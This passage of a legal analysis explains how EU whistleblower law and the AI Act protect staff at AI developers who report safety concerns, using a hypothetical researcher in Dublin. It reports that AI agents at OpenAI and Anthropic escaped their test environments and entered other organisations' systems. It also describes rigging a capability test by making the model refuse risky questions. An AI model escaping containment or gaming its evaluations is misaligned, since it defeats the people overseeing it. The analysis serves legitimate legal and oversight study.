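Under Article 21(5), the researcher need only show that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". According to the preamble, the burden falls on employers because they tend to give another reason for retaliating and have more resources to document it.

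Suppose the company dismisses the researcher on 2 November, two weeks after the release, and gives missed deadlines as the reason. The researcher can produce the acknowledgement of 9 September and the dismissal letter, and does not need an email in which a manager complains about the report. The company must then justify the dismissal, which will be difficult if colleagues missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs.

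A case is harder to decide if the deadlines were a real problem but managers would have overlooked them in anyone else. The company would lose under recital 93, which would require it to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report, but it might win under the wording of Article 21(5). The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* criticises the article's wording as loose enough to excuse reprisals. The network wants employers to show by clear and convincing evidence that they would have made the same decision without the report. A recital cannot override an article, but the recital's stricter test seems closer to the directive's purpose, because an employer that searches long enough will find a fault in anyone's record.

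The company could also argue that the manager who made the decision did not know who had reported. The researcher does not have to prove that the manager knew, but convincing evidence that the manager didn't know would probably defeat the presumption. It therefore helps to keep any message suggesting that a manager had guessed who reported.

A colleague whom the head of evaluations wrongly suspects of making the report has weaker protection. Article 4 extends the ban on retaliation to connected colleagues, but the presumption of retaliation in Article 21(5) mentions only the reporting person. Read literally, Article 21(5) would leave the colleague to prove the head's motive.

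### Remedies and penalties

The directive requires national law to provide full compensation and, as appropriate, interim relief, such as a court order that keeps a researcher in their job until the case ends. The preamble also mentions reinstatement and compensation for lost past and future income, legal expenses, and pain and suffering. Interim relief could be especially valuable in AI, where a project may end before the court case does. The preamble warns that if employers can pay compensation instead of reinstating people, larger organisations might do so systematically, and a developer worth billions could easily afford to.

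Article 23 requires member states to penalise anyone who retaliates, hinders reporting, brings vexatious proceedings or unlawfully reveals a reporting person's identity. The penalties can apply to individual managers as well as companies. They must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the directive sets no amounts, so an employer's financial risk depends on the country. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

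Under Article 20, people who are considering making a report should have free, independent advice. Governments must provide legal aid only in some kinds of case, and may choose whether to offer other financial help. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive for AI staff lists sources of support in several countries, including Transparency International Ireland's confidential helpline and free legal advice centre.

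### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

Almost everything the researcher would report is confidential. Article 21(2) protects them from liability for disclosing it if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. Article 21(7) lets them rely on this protection in lawsuits over trade secrets, defamation, copyright and data protection. According to the preamble, a company that brings such a lawsuit should have to prove that the researcher does not meet the conditions for protection.

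The disclosure must be necessary, and the preamble excludes "superfluous information" from protection, so the researcher should choose carefully what to hand over. They need to include the test result and the two drafts, and perhaps the logs, but not the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need to run a copy). This limit matters more than usual here because the model's 14 usable answers could help someone do harm. The AI Office might need those answers to check the allegation, but a newspaper could report the result without them.

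The Directive's preamble gives whistleblowers immunity for copying documents they can lawfully access, or taking them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it. They are also immune if they open a co-worker's emails, or files they don't normally use for work, where doing so would create only civil, administrative or employment liability. A person who commits a crime to get the information, for example by hacking, remains criminally liable under national law. At a developer with strict access controls, a researcher who borrows a colleague's password could commit such a crime without thinking of it as hacking.

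Article 3 leaves the rules on classified information and legal privilege intact. A researcher on a defence project should therefore get advice before reporting anything classified, and a report may have to leave out the general counsel's legal advice about the missing test.

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights, including an agreement signed before a dispute to settle it by arbitration instead of in court. A non-disclosure agreement still protects the company's ordinary secrets, but it cannot prevent a report that meets the directive's conditions.

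The same probably applies to severance agreements. If the company offered the researcher €100,000 never to contact the AI Office, that promise should be unenforceable, and the offer itself might count under Article 23 as an attempt to hinder reporting. It is less clear whether Article 24 would stop the researcher from settling an existing retaliation claim for money. Its reference to "pre-dispute" arbitration suggests the lawmakers worried most about people signing away their rights in advance.

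### Unvested shares

Many AI developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned in instalments, while they stay with the company. The directive does not mention this kind of pay, but Article 19 lists "financial loss" as a form of retaliation and Article 21(8) requires full compensation. Together, these provisions strongly suggest that an employer who fires someone in retaliation must also compensate them for the lost shares.

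The amount is harder to work out. Suppose the company dismisses the researcher when they have 1,200 unvested shares, which would have vested at 100 a month. A court rules in the researcher's favour a year later, by which time all the shares would have vested. The loss is €60,000 at the share price on the day of dismissal, €50, but €180,000 if the price has since risen to €150 and the court uses that price. The directive leaves the choice to national law, although the higher figure fits "full compensation" better if the researcher would have kept the shares. Reinstating the researcher and restoring the shares would avoid most of the problem.

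The ban on retaliation should also cover less obvious measures, such as leaving the researcher out of the next share award because of the report. It probably would not help someone who resigns in protest, unless the company drove them out, because the resignation itself causes the loss. The researcher also could not claim compensation for a fine that reduced the value of everyone's shares.

A researcher at an American developer's Irish subsidiary may receive shares from the parent under a plan governed by American law. Since Article 24 covers "any agreement", a clause cancelling the shares of anyone who reports a breach should have no effect in an Irish court, but an American court might disagree. The researcher would probably do better to seek damages from the Irish employer than to sue the parent for the shares.

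### Going to an authority

A person can report directly to a competent authority, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and follow it up diligently. It must give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. The preamble gives the example of a complex subject that needs a long investigation, and many allegations about AI models could fit that description. An authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must send it securely to one that can and tell the reporting person without delay. This helps a researcher who doesn't know which body supervises AI. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated a specialist recipient for AI reports, though its Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepted external reports.

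National law may let authorities close cases about breaches that are "clearly minor". The preamble discusses this power alongside breaches of ancillary rules, including documentation duties, so the company might argue that the missing test is only a paperwork error. That argument is weak when the missing result shows that a model gave usable help with a dangerous task. If the authority closed the case, it would have to give the researcher its reasons, and the researcher could ask a court to review the decision.

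### Going public

Article 15 protects people who go public after reporting externally, whether or not they reported internally first, if nobody took appropriate action in time. Koivula and Koch describe the condition as having reported "internally or externally", but Article 15(1)(a) requires an external report. A researcher who reported only to the company would need to rely on one of the article's other grounds to be protected when going public.

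Under the preamble, whether an authority took appropriate action is judged objectively, so a researcher who disagrees with its careful conclusion can't assume that they may publish. Even closing a case as clearly minor can be appropriate. This ground is also slow. If the researcher goes to an authority on 28 September, the three-month period ends on 28 December, ten weeks after the release.

A person may go public sooner if they reasonably believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". Article 15 gives an emergency and a "risk of irreversible damage" as examples. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would be irreversible, and the words "may" and "risk" set no minimum probability. The researcher therefore needs reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe, but does not have to show that one is likely.

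The danger must still be imminent or manifest. Recital 80 lists irreversible damage as an alternative to such danger, but Article 15 treats it as an example, and the article prevails. A release planned for next Monday could create an imminent danger even if nobody misused the model until spring, because the misuse may be impossible to prevent after the release. This argument is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. A company that runs the model on its own computers can argue that it could withdraw the model. The researcher could answer that the company can't withdraw instructions a user has already obtained.

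Someone who fears that AI will escape human control in five years has a much weaker case. The fear may be justified, but the danger is not imminent, experts disagree about how obvious it is, and an authority would have time to investigate. A court would probably hesitate to read Article 15 as letting staff publish trade secrets over any disagreement about long-term risk.

The danger must also come from the breach. The Dublin company could argue that the incomplete documents cannot hurt anyone and that any danger comes from the model. The researcher could reply that the omission may stop the AI Office from learning of the danger in time, which seems a good answer when the release is days away. The researcher's position would be stronger if the company had also broken a duty to assess or reduce the risk. Article 15 offers no protection, however great the danger, if there is no breach and no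 reasonable ground to believe there is one.

Finally, a person may go public if they reasonably believe that an external report would lead to retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. A general shortage of staff at the authority is unlikely to be enough, because Article 15 requires a low prospect "due to the particular circumstances of the case". A researcher would therefore have a weak argument if they said only that the AI Office's evaluation unit, which has 36 people according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), cannot check every claim in time. They would have a better argument if the Office had refused to look at the evidence before the release.

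Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often treating it as a last resort. Anyone considering public disclosure should first get advice on their own country's law.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The tool is for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Former employees can also use it, according to the Commission's guidance, as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

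A person can submit a report and documents anonymously in any official EU language. According to the European Commission, a secure inbox then lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name.

Three staff members receive all the reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and the Office needs the reporting person's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The Initiative, which gave the Office some advice on the channel's policies, thinks the safeguards look strong but says it cannot verify how they work in practice.

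Pingen also gives the Office's response times. The table compares them with a national authority's deadlines for a report made on 28 September 2026, counting the months from that date.

| | National authority | AI Office's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 5 October (seven days) | 7 October (seven working days) |
| Decision on whether it can handle the case | No fixed deadline | 16 October (14 working days) |
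| Feedback | 28 December, or 28 March 2027 in justified cases | 28 December, or 28 March 2027 in exceptional cases |

The Office could therefore take until the Friday before the Monday release just to decide whether the case is within its powers. A researcher with an urgent concern should put the release date at the top of the report.

Until 2 August 2026, someone who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act relied mainly on the Office keeping their identity secret. The Commission warned that they had no legal protection if their employer retaliated for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Since that date, the directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches. When the tool launched, the Commission also said the directive might already cover some AI matters, such as product safety and data protection, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025).

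It is less clear whether someone who reported in June 2026 and lost their job in September would be protected. Protection under Article 6 depends on what the person reasonably believed when they reported, so the employer could argue that the AI Act was not yet covered in June. Sending the report again after 2 August would be a sensible precaution if the breach is continuing or the Office has not dealt with it.

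The directive defines external reporting as reporting to national authorities, so it is uncertain whether a report to the AI Office counts as the first step towards a protected public disclosure. The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities, which suggests that such a report should count. Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office's reporting tool opened, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. A cautious researcher could report to both a national authority and the AI Office.

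Workers in the United States can also use the tool, but the Office cannot protect them from retaliation, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. AIWI adds that some may qualify for protection under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if the company materially misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure.

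AIWI quotes the Office as welcoming information on possible violations of the AI Act and on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The directive protects a narrower range of reports, so the Office may accept a report about a dangerous but lawful practice, and the person who sent it may still have no claim if their employer finds out and fires them.

### The complaint tools

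The AI Office also runs two channels for complaints, and the similar names make it easy to choose the wrong one.

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Channel for downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies whose AI systems are built on another company's model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and AI systems the Office supervises | AI systems that only the Office supervises | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act |
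| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |

The complaint tool is based on Article 85 of the AI Act. It covers systems such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Dublin researcher's concern about the missing test would therefore go through the whistleblower tool.

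A start-up that builds a product on the Dublin company's model could use the third channel, which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes. The start-up must email a signed form with its reasons. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps these files for ten years after closing them, and the company complained about can gain access to them to defend itself. These rules are a serious drawback for a start-up that depends on the model, and a much worse one for an employee.

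An employee who used a complaint form by mistake would not necessarily lose protection, because the directive covers reports to EU bodies without specifying a form. But they would give up their anonymity. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems outside the Office's powers, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

A year after the whistleblower tool opened, the Commission's page on it gives no figures for reports received or investigations opened, and there appear to be no official figures elsewhere. Article 27 of the directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on external reports, where they are available centrally, but does not require this of the AI Office. Staff deciding whether to trust the tool have the Office's promises but no public record of results.

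## Which AI concerns count as breaches of EU law

The Dublin researcher's position has so far depended on the assumption that leaving a failed safety test out of the documents for the AI Office breaches EU law. If no rule forbids the omission, the researcher may have no claim when the company retaliates. Whether a concern about AI counts as a breach depends on the directive's definition and, since 2 August 2026, on the AI Act.

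### Laws, not topics

A report qualifies only if it concerns one of the laws that the directive's annex lists under the ten areas named in Article 2. The public health laws cover blood and organs, medicines, patients' rights and tobacco, and none of them prohibits a company from releasing a chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen. The nuclear safety laws cover installations, waste, radiation exposure and contaminated food, so they do not apply to a model that explains how to build a bomb.

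Copyright, discrimination and working conditions are not among the ten areas. An engineer who learned in 2024 that a developer was training on pirated books could not rely on copyright law to qualify for protection. Under Article 27, the Commission must consider adding health and safety at work. This addition would help data workers who label violent images all day.

Article 2 also covers breaches "relating to the internal market", without listing specific laws. A court would probably keep this phrase close to the article's examples, which are competition, state aid and corporate tax. A wider reading could include much of the EU's business regulation, including the AI Act, because the EU adopted it to make the internal market work. The directive would then have covered every breach of the AI Act from the start, but the annex would be largely redundant, because many of the laws it lists have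 the same legal basis.

### Unlawful acts, abuses and breaches still to come

Most breaches are unlawful acts or omissions. Under Article 5(1), acts that defeat a rule's object or purpose also count, which recital 42 explains as abusive practices that look lawful in form.

A developer that must test its model for dangerous abilities defeats the purpose of testing if it first instructs the model to refuse every risky question, even if no rule prescribes the right method. The company has a test report, but the test could not have found anything. Training a smaller model to stay out of the AI Act's strictest class, however, is ordinary compliance, because the developer avoids the duties by not building the kind of model they are for.

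A court would be unlikely to hold that every dangerous release defeats the purpose of the AI Act, because the Act's specific duties would then be unnecessary. An employee might still argue this, since the Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health and safety.

The directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", regardless of how likely they are to cause harm. If a developer is about to release a model without running a test that the law requires, a breach is very likely, even if the chance that the model kills anyone is one in a thousand. An engineer who is almost certain that a model will hurt people, but expects the company to follow every rule, has no breach to report. Someone who merely thinks that managers might break a rule next year doesn't have one either.

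### Reasonable mistakes

A researcher can't be expected to apply these definitions as a judge would. Article 6(1)(a) requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the directive's scope, so a researcher who is wrong about both can still be protected.

A mistake about the facts is the simpler case. Suppose a faulty scoring script counted 14 of the Dublin model's 50 answers as usable when none were. The researcher read the log correctly and had no reason to doubt the script, so they keep their protection. They would lose it if a colleague had shown them the fault a week before they reported.

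A researcher can also be honestly mistaken about whether a duty applies to the company. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If an internal presentation gave the figure as 2 × 10²⁵ when it was actually 8 × 10²⁴, the researcher might report a breach of duties that the company never had. The presentation would still be a reasonable ground for believing that those duties applied.

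The directive does not specify how much law a reporting person should know. Recital 32 refers to the circumstances and the information available to them at the time, which suggests that a court should expect less legal knowledge from an engineer than from the company's general counsel. If lawyers publicly disagree about whether the AI Act covers an activity, it is also hard to call an engineer unreasonable for believing that it does.

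Under recital 43, people are not protected if they report unsubstantiated rumours or information that is already fully public. Even when the test protects a person, a handler who finds that no covered law applies can close the case without doing anything about the danger. A researcher who writes "I know this is legal, but it frightens me" also gives the employer evidence that the researcher did not believe they were reporting a breach. Explaining which duty the company seems to have broken is safer, although the directive does not require this.

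### What the directive covered before August 2026

Some concerns about AI counted as breaches of EU law long before the Directive covered the AI Act, because older laws in the Directive's annex apply to AI products as they do to others. Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, made this argument about product safety, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The laws on data protection, consumer protection and network security also apply to AI products.

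| Concern | Law in the annex | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A talking toy tells children how to start a fire | General product safety and toy safety rules | Less clear for a chatbot that people use only online |
| A developer trains on users' medical conversations without a legal basis | GDPR | Covers only personal data |
| A developer advertises an app as having passed safety tests that it failed | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Covers claims to consumers, not to businesses or regulators |
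| A cloud provider hides a serious attack on its service | Network and information security rules | Bind only certain sectors and services |

The EU has since replaced some of these laws, including the ones on general product safety and network security. Under recital 19, a reference in the annex to an old law means its replacement.

These laws covered the ordinary harms of AI products fairly well, but covered the most severe risks only incidentally. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may contain no unlawful personal data and involve no false advertising, and the theft of its weights might not involve personal data either. Before August 2026, a researcher worried about such risks would have had to find some other irregularity to report.

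The older laws are still useful to staff because they apply whether or not the AI Act does. If a model being tested breaks into another company's systems and copies customer records, the developer may have violated the GDPR, which has no general exemption for AI research.

### Article 87 and the missing entry in the annex

Article 87 of the AI Act provides that the Whistleblowing Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. Recital 172, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), explains that whistleblowers who report infringements of the Act should have protection under EU law.

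The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, but some parts applied earlier. Article 87, which extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, was not one of them. Staff therefore could not count on protection for reporting breaches of the Act's bans during the first 18 months the bans applied, or of its rules for general-purpose models during their first year.

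Other EU laws were brought under the directive in a more conventional way, through provisions that added them to its annex. These include laws on crowdfunding, large digital platforms, crypto-assets, fluorinated gases and money laundering, and the directive on corporate sustainability. Lawmakers signed the last of these on 13 June 2024, the same day as the AI Act. The AI Act's full title lists nine other laws that it amended, including the directive that lets consumer groups sue on behalf of many people, but not the whistleblowing directive.

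The EU did not later correct the whistleblowing directive's omission of the AI Act. The AI Act is absent from the directive's consolidated text, as amended by the European Parliament and Council up to 30 December 2024, which was still the current version on the EU's legal database in May 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its title names two other laws that it changes, neither of which is the whistleblowing directive.

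The AI Act's absence from the directive's annex probably makes no difference at EU level. The Act has the same legal rank as the directive and is newer, so lawmakers could use it to widen the directive's scope without amending the annex. However, Article 87 of the Act refers to "infringements", while the directive's "breaches" include acts that only defeat a rule's purpose. An employer could therefore argue that acts that only defeat the AI Act's purpose are not covered. The better reading is that Article 87 brings in the whole directive, including its definitions, but an employee with a choice would be safer reporting something plainly unlawful.

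### Whether national laws had to change

The AI Act's absence from the directive's annex could matter more in national courts, because Article 87 of the Act refers to a directive, and judges will apply their own country's whistleblowing statute. A statute that covers breaches of law in general already covers breaches of the AI Act, but one that copied the annex as a closed list may omit the Act.

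Ireland is an easy case because its definition of wrongdoing includes failure to comply with any legal obligation, except one under the worker's own contract. Ireland also passed its own AI law in 2026, which set up the AI Office of Ireland as the country's main point of contact for the AI Act, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. This office is separate from the Commission's AI Office.

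The question is harder to answer in Germany. Section 2 of its whistleblower protection act covers all crimes, but it covers administrative offences only if the rule broken protects life, limb, health or the rights of employees. It covers other breaches only if they fall under a listed subject, such as product safety and conformity, consumer rights, data protection or IT security. A researcher in Munich should check whether the list in force on the day of the report names the AI Act, because if it does, breaches of that Act are covered.

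If it does not, the Munich researcher has to fit the report under an existing heading. Product safety and conformity is the best candidate, because the AI Act borrows much of its structure from product law. This heading suits AI built into a machine better than a general-purpose model, which is not obviously a product in the traditional sense. The researcher might also argue that a missing safety assessment violates a rule protecting life and health. But the German provision concerns administrative offences, and the power to fine providers of general-purpose models belongs to the Commission.

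The researcher would still have two arguments if there were such a gap. The first is that national courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as the wording of the national law allows, so a German judge could read "product conformity" broadly. The second is that Article 87 binds the company directly because it is part of a regulation. The company would reply that the articles Article 87 refers to require member states to ban retaliation but impose no duties on employers. The company's reply is stronger on the wording, although a court might hesitate to leave Article 87 without any effect for private employees.

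Staff of a state-owned laboratory would be better off, since people can sometimes rely on a directive directly against the state. Someone who was fired by a private company and lost in court because of a gap in national law could try to sue the state for damages, but that remedy is slow and uncertain. Article 87 set no separate deadline for changing national laws, so states that needed to change theirs had the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and August 2026. Any state that missed that date has since been failing to apply EU law. Even where national law has a gap, Article 87 makes it easy to defend an employee's belief that the report was within the directive's scope.

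### How Article 55 turns risks into breaches

Most of the AI Act has little to do with catastrophic risk. Article 55 is the main exception. It applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and gives them four duties:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
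- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- to protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against attack

Article 55 requires companies to take certain steps to assess and address the dangers of their models, but it does not forbid dangerous models. A company commits a breach if it fails to take those steps. Whether a researcher's concern counts as a breach therefore depends less on whether the model is safe than on how the company investigated the danger and what it did about its findings.

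| Concern about a model with systemic risk | Breach of Article 55? |
|---|---|
| The company never tested whether the model helps with biological weapons | Very probably |
| Tests found a serious danger and the company added no safeguards | Very probably |
| An intruder could easily copy the model's weights | Probably |
| The company did not report a serious incident to the AI Office | Yes |
| The company added safeguards that the researcher considers too weak | Unclear |
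| The company followed good methods and reached a conclusion the researcher rejects | Probably not |

Most disagreements between safety researchers and their managers are likely to fall in the last two rows. Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain, and signatories of the Code of Practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a company released a model that failed the company's own criteria, the researcher has strong evidence of a breach. If the model passed because the criteria were lax, the researcher has to argue that such criteria do not amount to mitigation at all, which is difficult to do when their job may be at risk.

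Breaking the voluntary Code is not itself a breach of EU law, but a signatory that does so needs another way to show that it complies with Article 55. A report should therefore mention both the Code measure and the underlying duty in the Act.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Leaving out the failed test in the Dublin case very probably breaches that duty, whether or not the model has systemic risk. If the model does have systemic risk, the company has also failed to document its testing properly under Article 55. On 7 September the company had not yet released the model or sent the documents, but it had set a release date, so a breach was very likely to occur and the assumption holds.

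The directive does not list copyright, but the engineer with the pirated books can now report a breach of the AI Act if the developer lacks or ignores the copyright policy that Article 53 requires.

Failures to report incidents may be the clearest cases. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the AI Act required about an incident in May 2026. An employee needs to know only what happened and that the company did not tell the AI Office, and does not have to judge how dangerous the model is.

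### Duties that do not apply yet

The July 2026 amendments postponed the largest set of duties in the AI Act, those for high-risk AI systems, and no one can breach them until they apply. High-risk systems include AI used for hiring, education, policing, migration control and access to essential services, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The table combines the new dates, as given in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and by McCann FitzGerald, with the earlier ones.

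| Rules in the AI Act | Companies must comply from | Directive covers reports of breaches from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 December 2026 at the latest | The same date |
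| Bans on AI for sexual abuse material and fake intimate images | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 111, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a report about one of these models may describe something that is not yet a breach.

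An engineer might discover in December 2026 that a hiring tool rejects older applicants because nobody checked its training data. From December 2027, the lack of checks would breach the high-risk rules. Until then, the engineer could try to report it as a potential breach if the company has decided to keep selling the tool unchanged. But the company has a year to fix the fault and can easily say that it will, so the engineer would struggle to show that a breach is very likely. The GDPR is a better basis for the report because it requires fair processing of applicants' data and restricts decisions that a computer makes alone.

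White & Case note that the delay covers only Chapter III of the AI Act, so transparency duties still apply to high-risk systems. The delay also does not affect general-purpose models. An employee worried that a general-purpose model helps users with weapons is therefore in a stronger position, for now, than one worried about a hiring tool that is already rejecting applicants.

### Research before release

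Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development until the provider places the model on the market or puts the system into service. This exclusion is awkward for whistleblowers at AI developers, because much of what they see happens during research and testing.

Article 55, however, requires providers to address risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code applies them over the same period, and its signatories commit to assessing risks before release. The two articles are hard to reconcile if a model's development is entirely outside the Act.

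One way to reconcile them is to ask whether the company releases the model. If it does, its work during development counts towards whether it met Article 55, and a developer that assessed nothing for six months cannot make up for that on launch day. Until then, a report about poor testing concerns a potential breach, and the planned release makes the breach likely. On this reading, Article 2(8) leaves researchers free to experiment but does not excuse a provider that launches a model without having done the necessary work. A model that the company abandons would stay outside the Act.

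The exclusion also ends at release, so if a company is testing a model that customers already use, Article 55 applies in full. Article 2(8) makes an exception to the exclusion for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a provider does deliberately, to collect data on a system used for its intended purpose, so the exception is unlikely to cover an agent that escapes a test environment and gets into a real company's systems.

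### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use their best models before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Some models may never go on sale. Laws in California and New York expressly require developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but as Delaney and colleagues point out, the AI Act does not specify whether it covers such use.

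Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. He proposes that Article 2(8) keeps a model outside the Act while the company is still building and testing it, and that the Act applies once the company puts the model to work, for instance in its legal department or to write software. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

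The argument draws partly on the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". This fits a developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased system, but fits less well if only staff in San Francisco use it. The definition also concerns AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models.

Lawyers look to recital 97 and the Commission's guidance to decide whether the Act covers a model used only internally. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that it generally does not, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. Freshfields notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some use in internal processes, as well as offering the model through an app. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a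 model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

The exceptions could be broad at an AI developer. If an unreleased model writes and maintains the code that runs the company's public chatbot, it is arguably essential to a service. If it reads customers' conversations to look for misuse, it affects their rights. The most disputed case is a model that a company uses to design its next model. The company would call this research and rely on Article 2(6), but an employee could answer that the purpose is to make a better product, which is not solely scientific. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider, but it cannot extend the scope of the Act.

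Given this disagreement, an employee who reports dangerous internal use today would have a good case that they had reasonable grounds under Article 6. The AI Office's ability to address the danger is less certain.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is now testing how far the research exclusion goes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests for information, in August, included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already handed over documents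 voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient.

The Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These questions closely follow the duties in Article 55, which suggests that the Commission thinks the article may apply.

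Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission said only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exclusion.

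The case against the Commission starts from the view that the AI Act is product legislation. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it that way to Soares, saying it is built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Other lawyers go further and argue that, because of the exclusion, the Act does not cover testing. Even Brando Benifei, who believes the Office has the powers it needs, spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

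However, the Commission has already treated one incident during testing as something OpenAI had to report, which makes little sense if the Act does not apply to testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) also argues that the July incident at OpenAI was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. Whether the Act applies may depend on which model was involved. The exclusion should not apply if a company was testing a model already on the market. If the model was for internal research only, the company has a much stronger argument for exclusion, and Andrš cites OpenAI's finding that such a model had the broadest confirmed role in the July incident.

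Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could instead examine whether the companies kept their commitments under the Code, which both have signed. That would avoid part of the dispute, since the Code expressly covers the period before release. But it would give staff weaker grounds for protection, because the directive protects reports about breaches of law.

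If an employee finds in December 2026 that a test environment is insecure and reports it as a breach, the employer would struggle to call that belief unreasonable, because the regulator is already investigating two companies on the same basis. If the Court of Justice later decides that the exclusion covers such tests, the employee should keep their protection. A colleague who made the same report after the judgment would need to identify a different breach.

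## Risk concerns that break no law

Some of the conduct that worries staff at AI developers would be lawful even if the Commission won every dispute about the scope of the AI Act. A company can test a model by accepted methods, document the results honestly and release it, and a researcher there may still have good reason to fear that it will lead to deaths. A lawful risk concern is a worry that a developer's conduct could cause serious harm although it breaks no law in force. The directive protects someone who reports such a concern only if they reasonably, but wrongly, believed they were reporting a breach. Some national laws and a Californian statute go further, but none covers every lawful risk concern.

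### The "right to warn" letter

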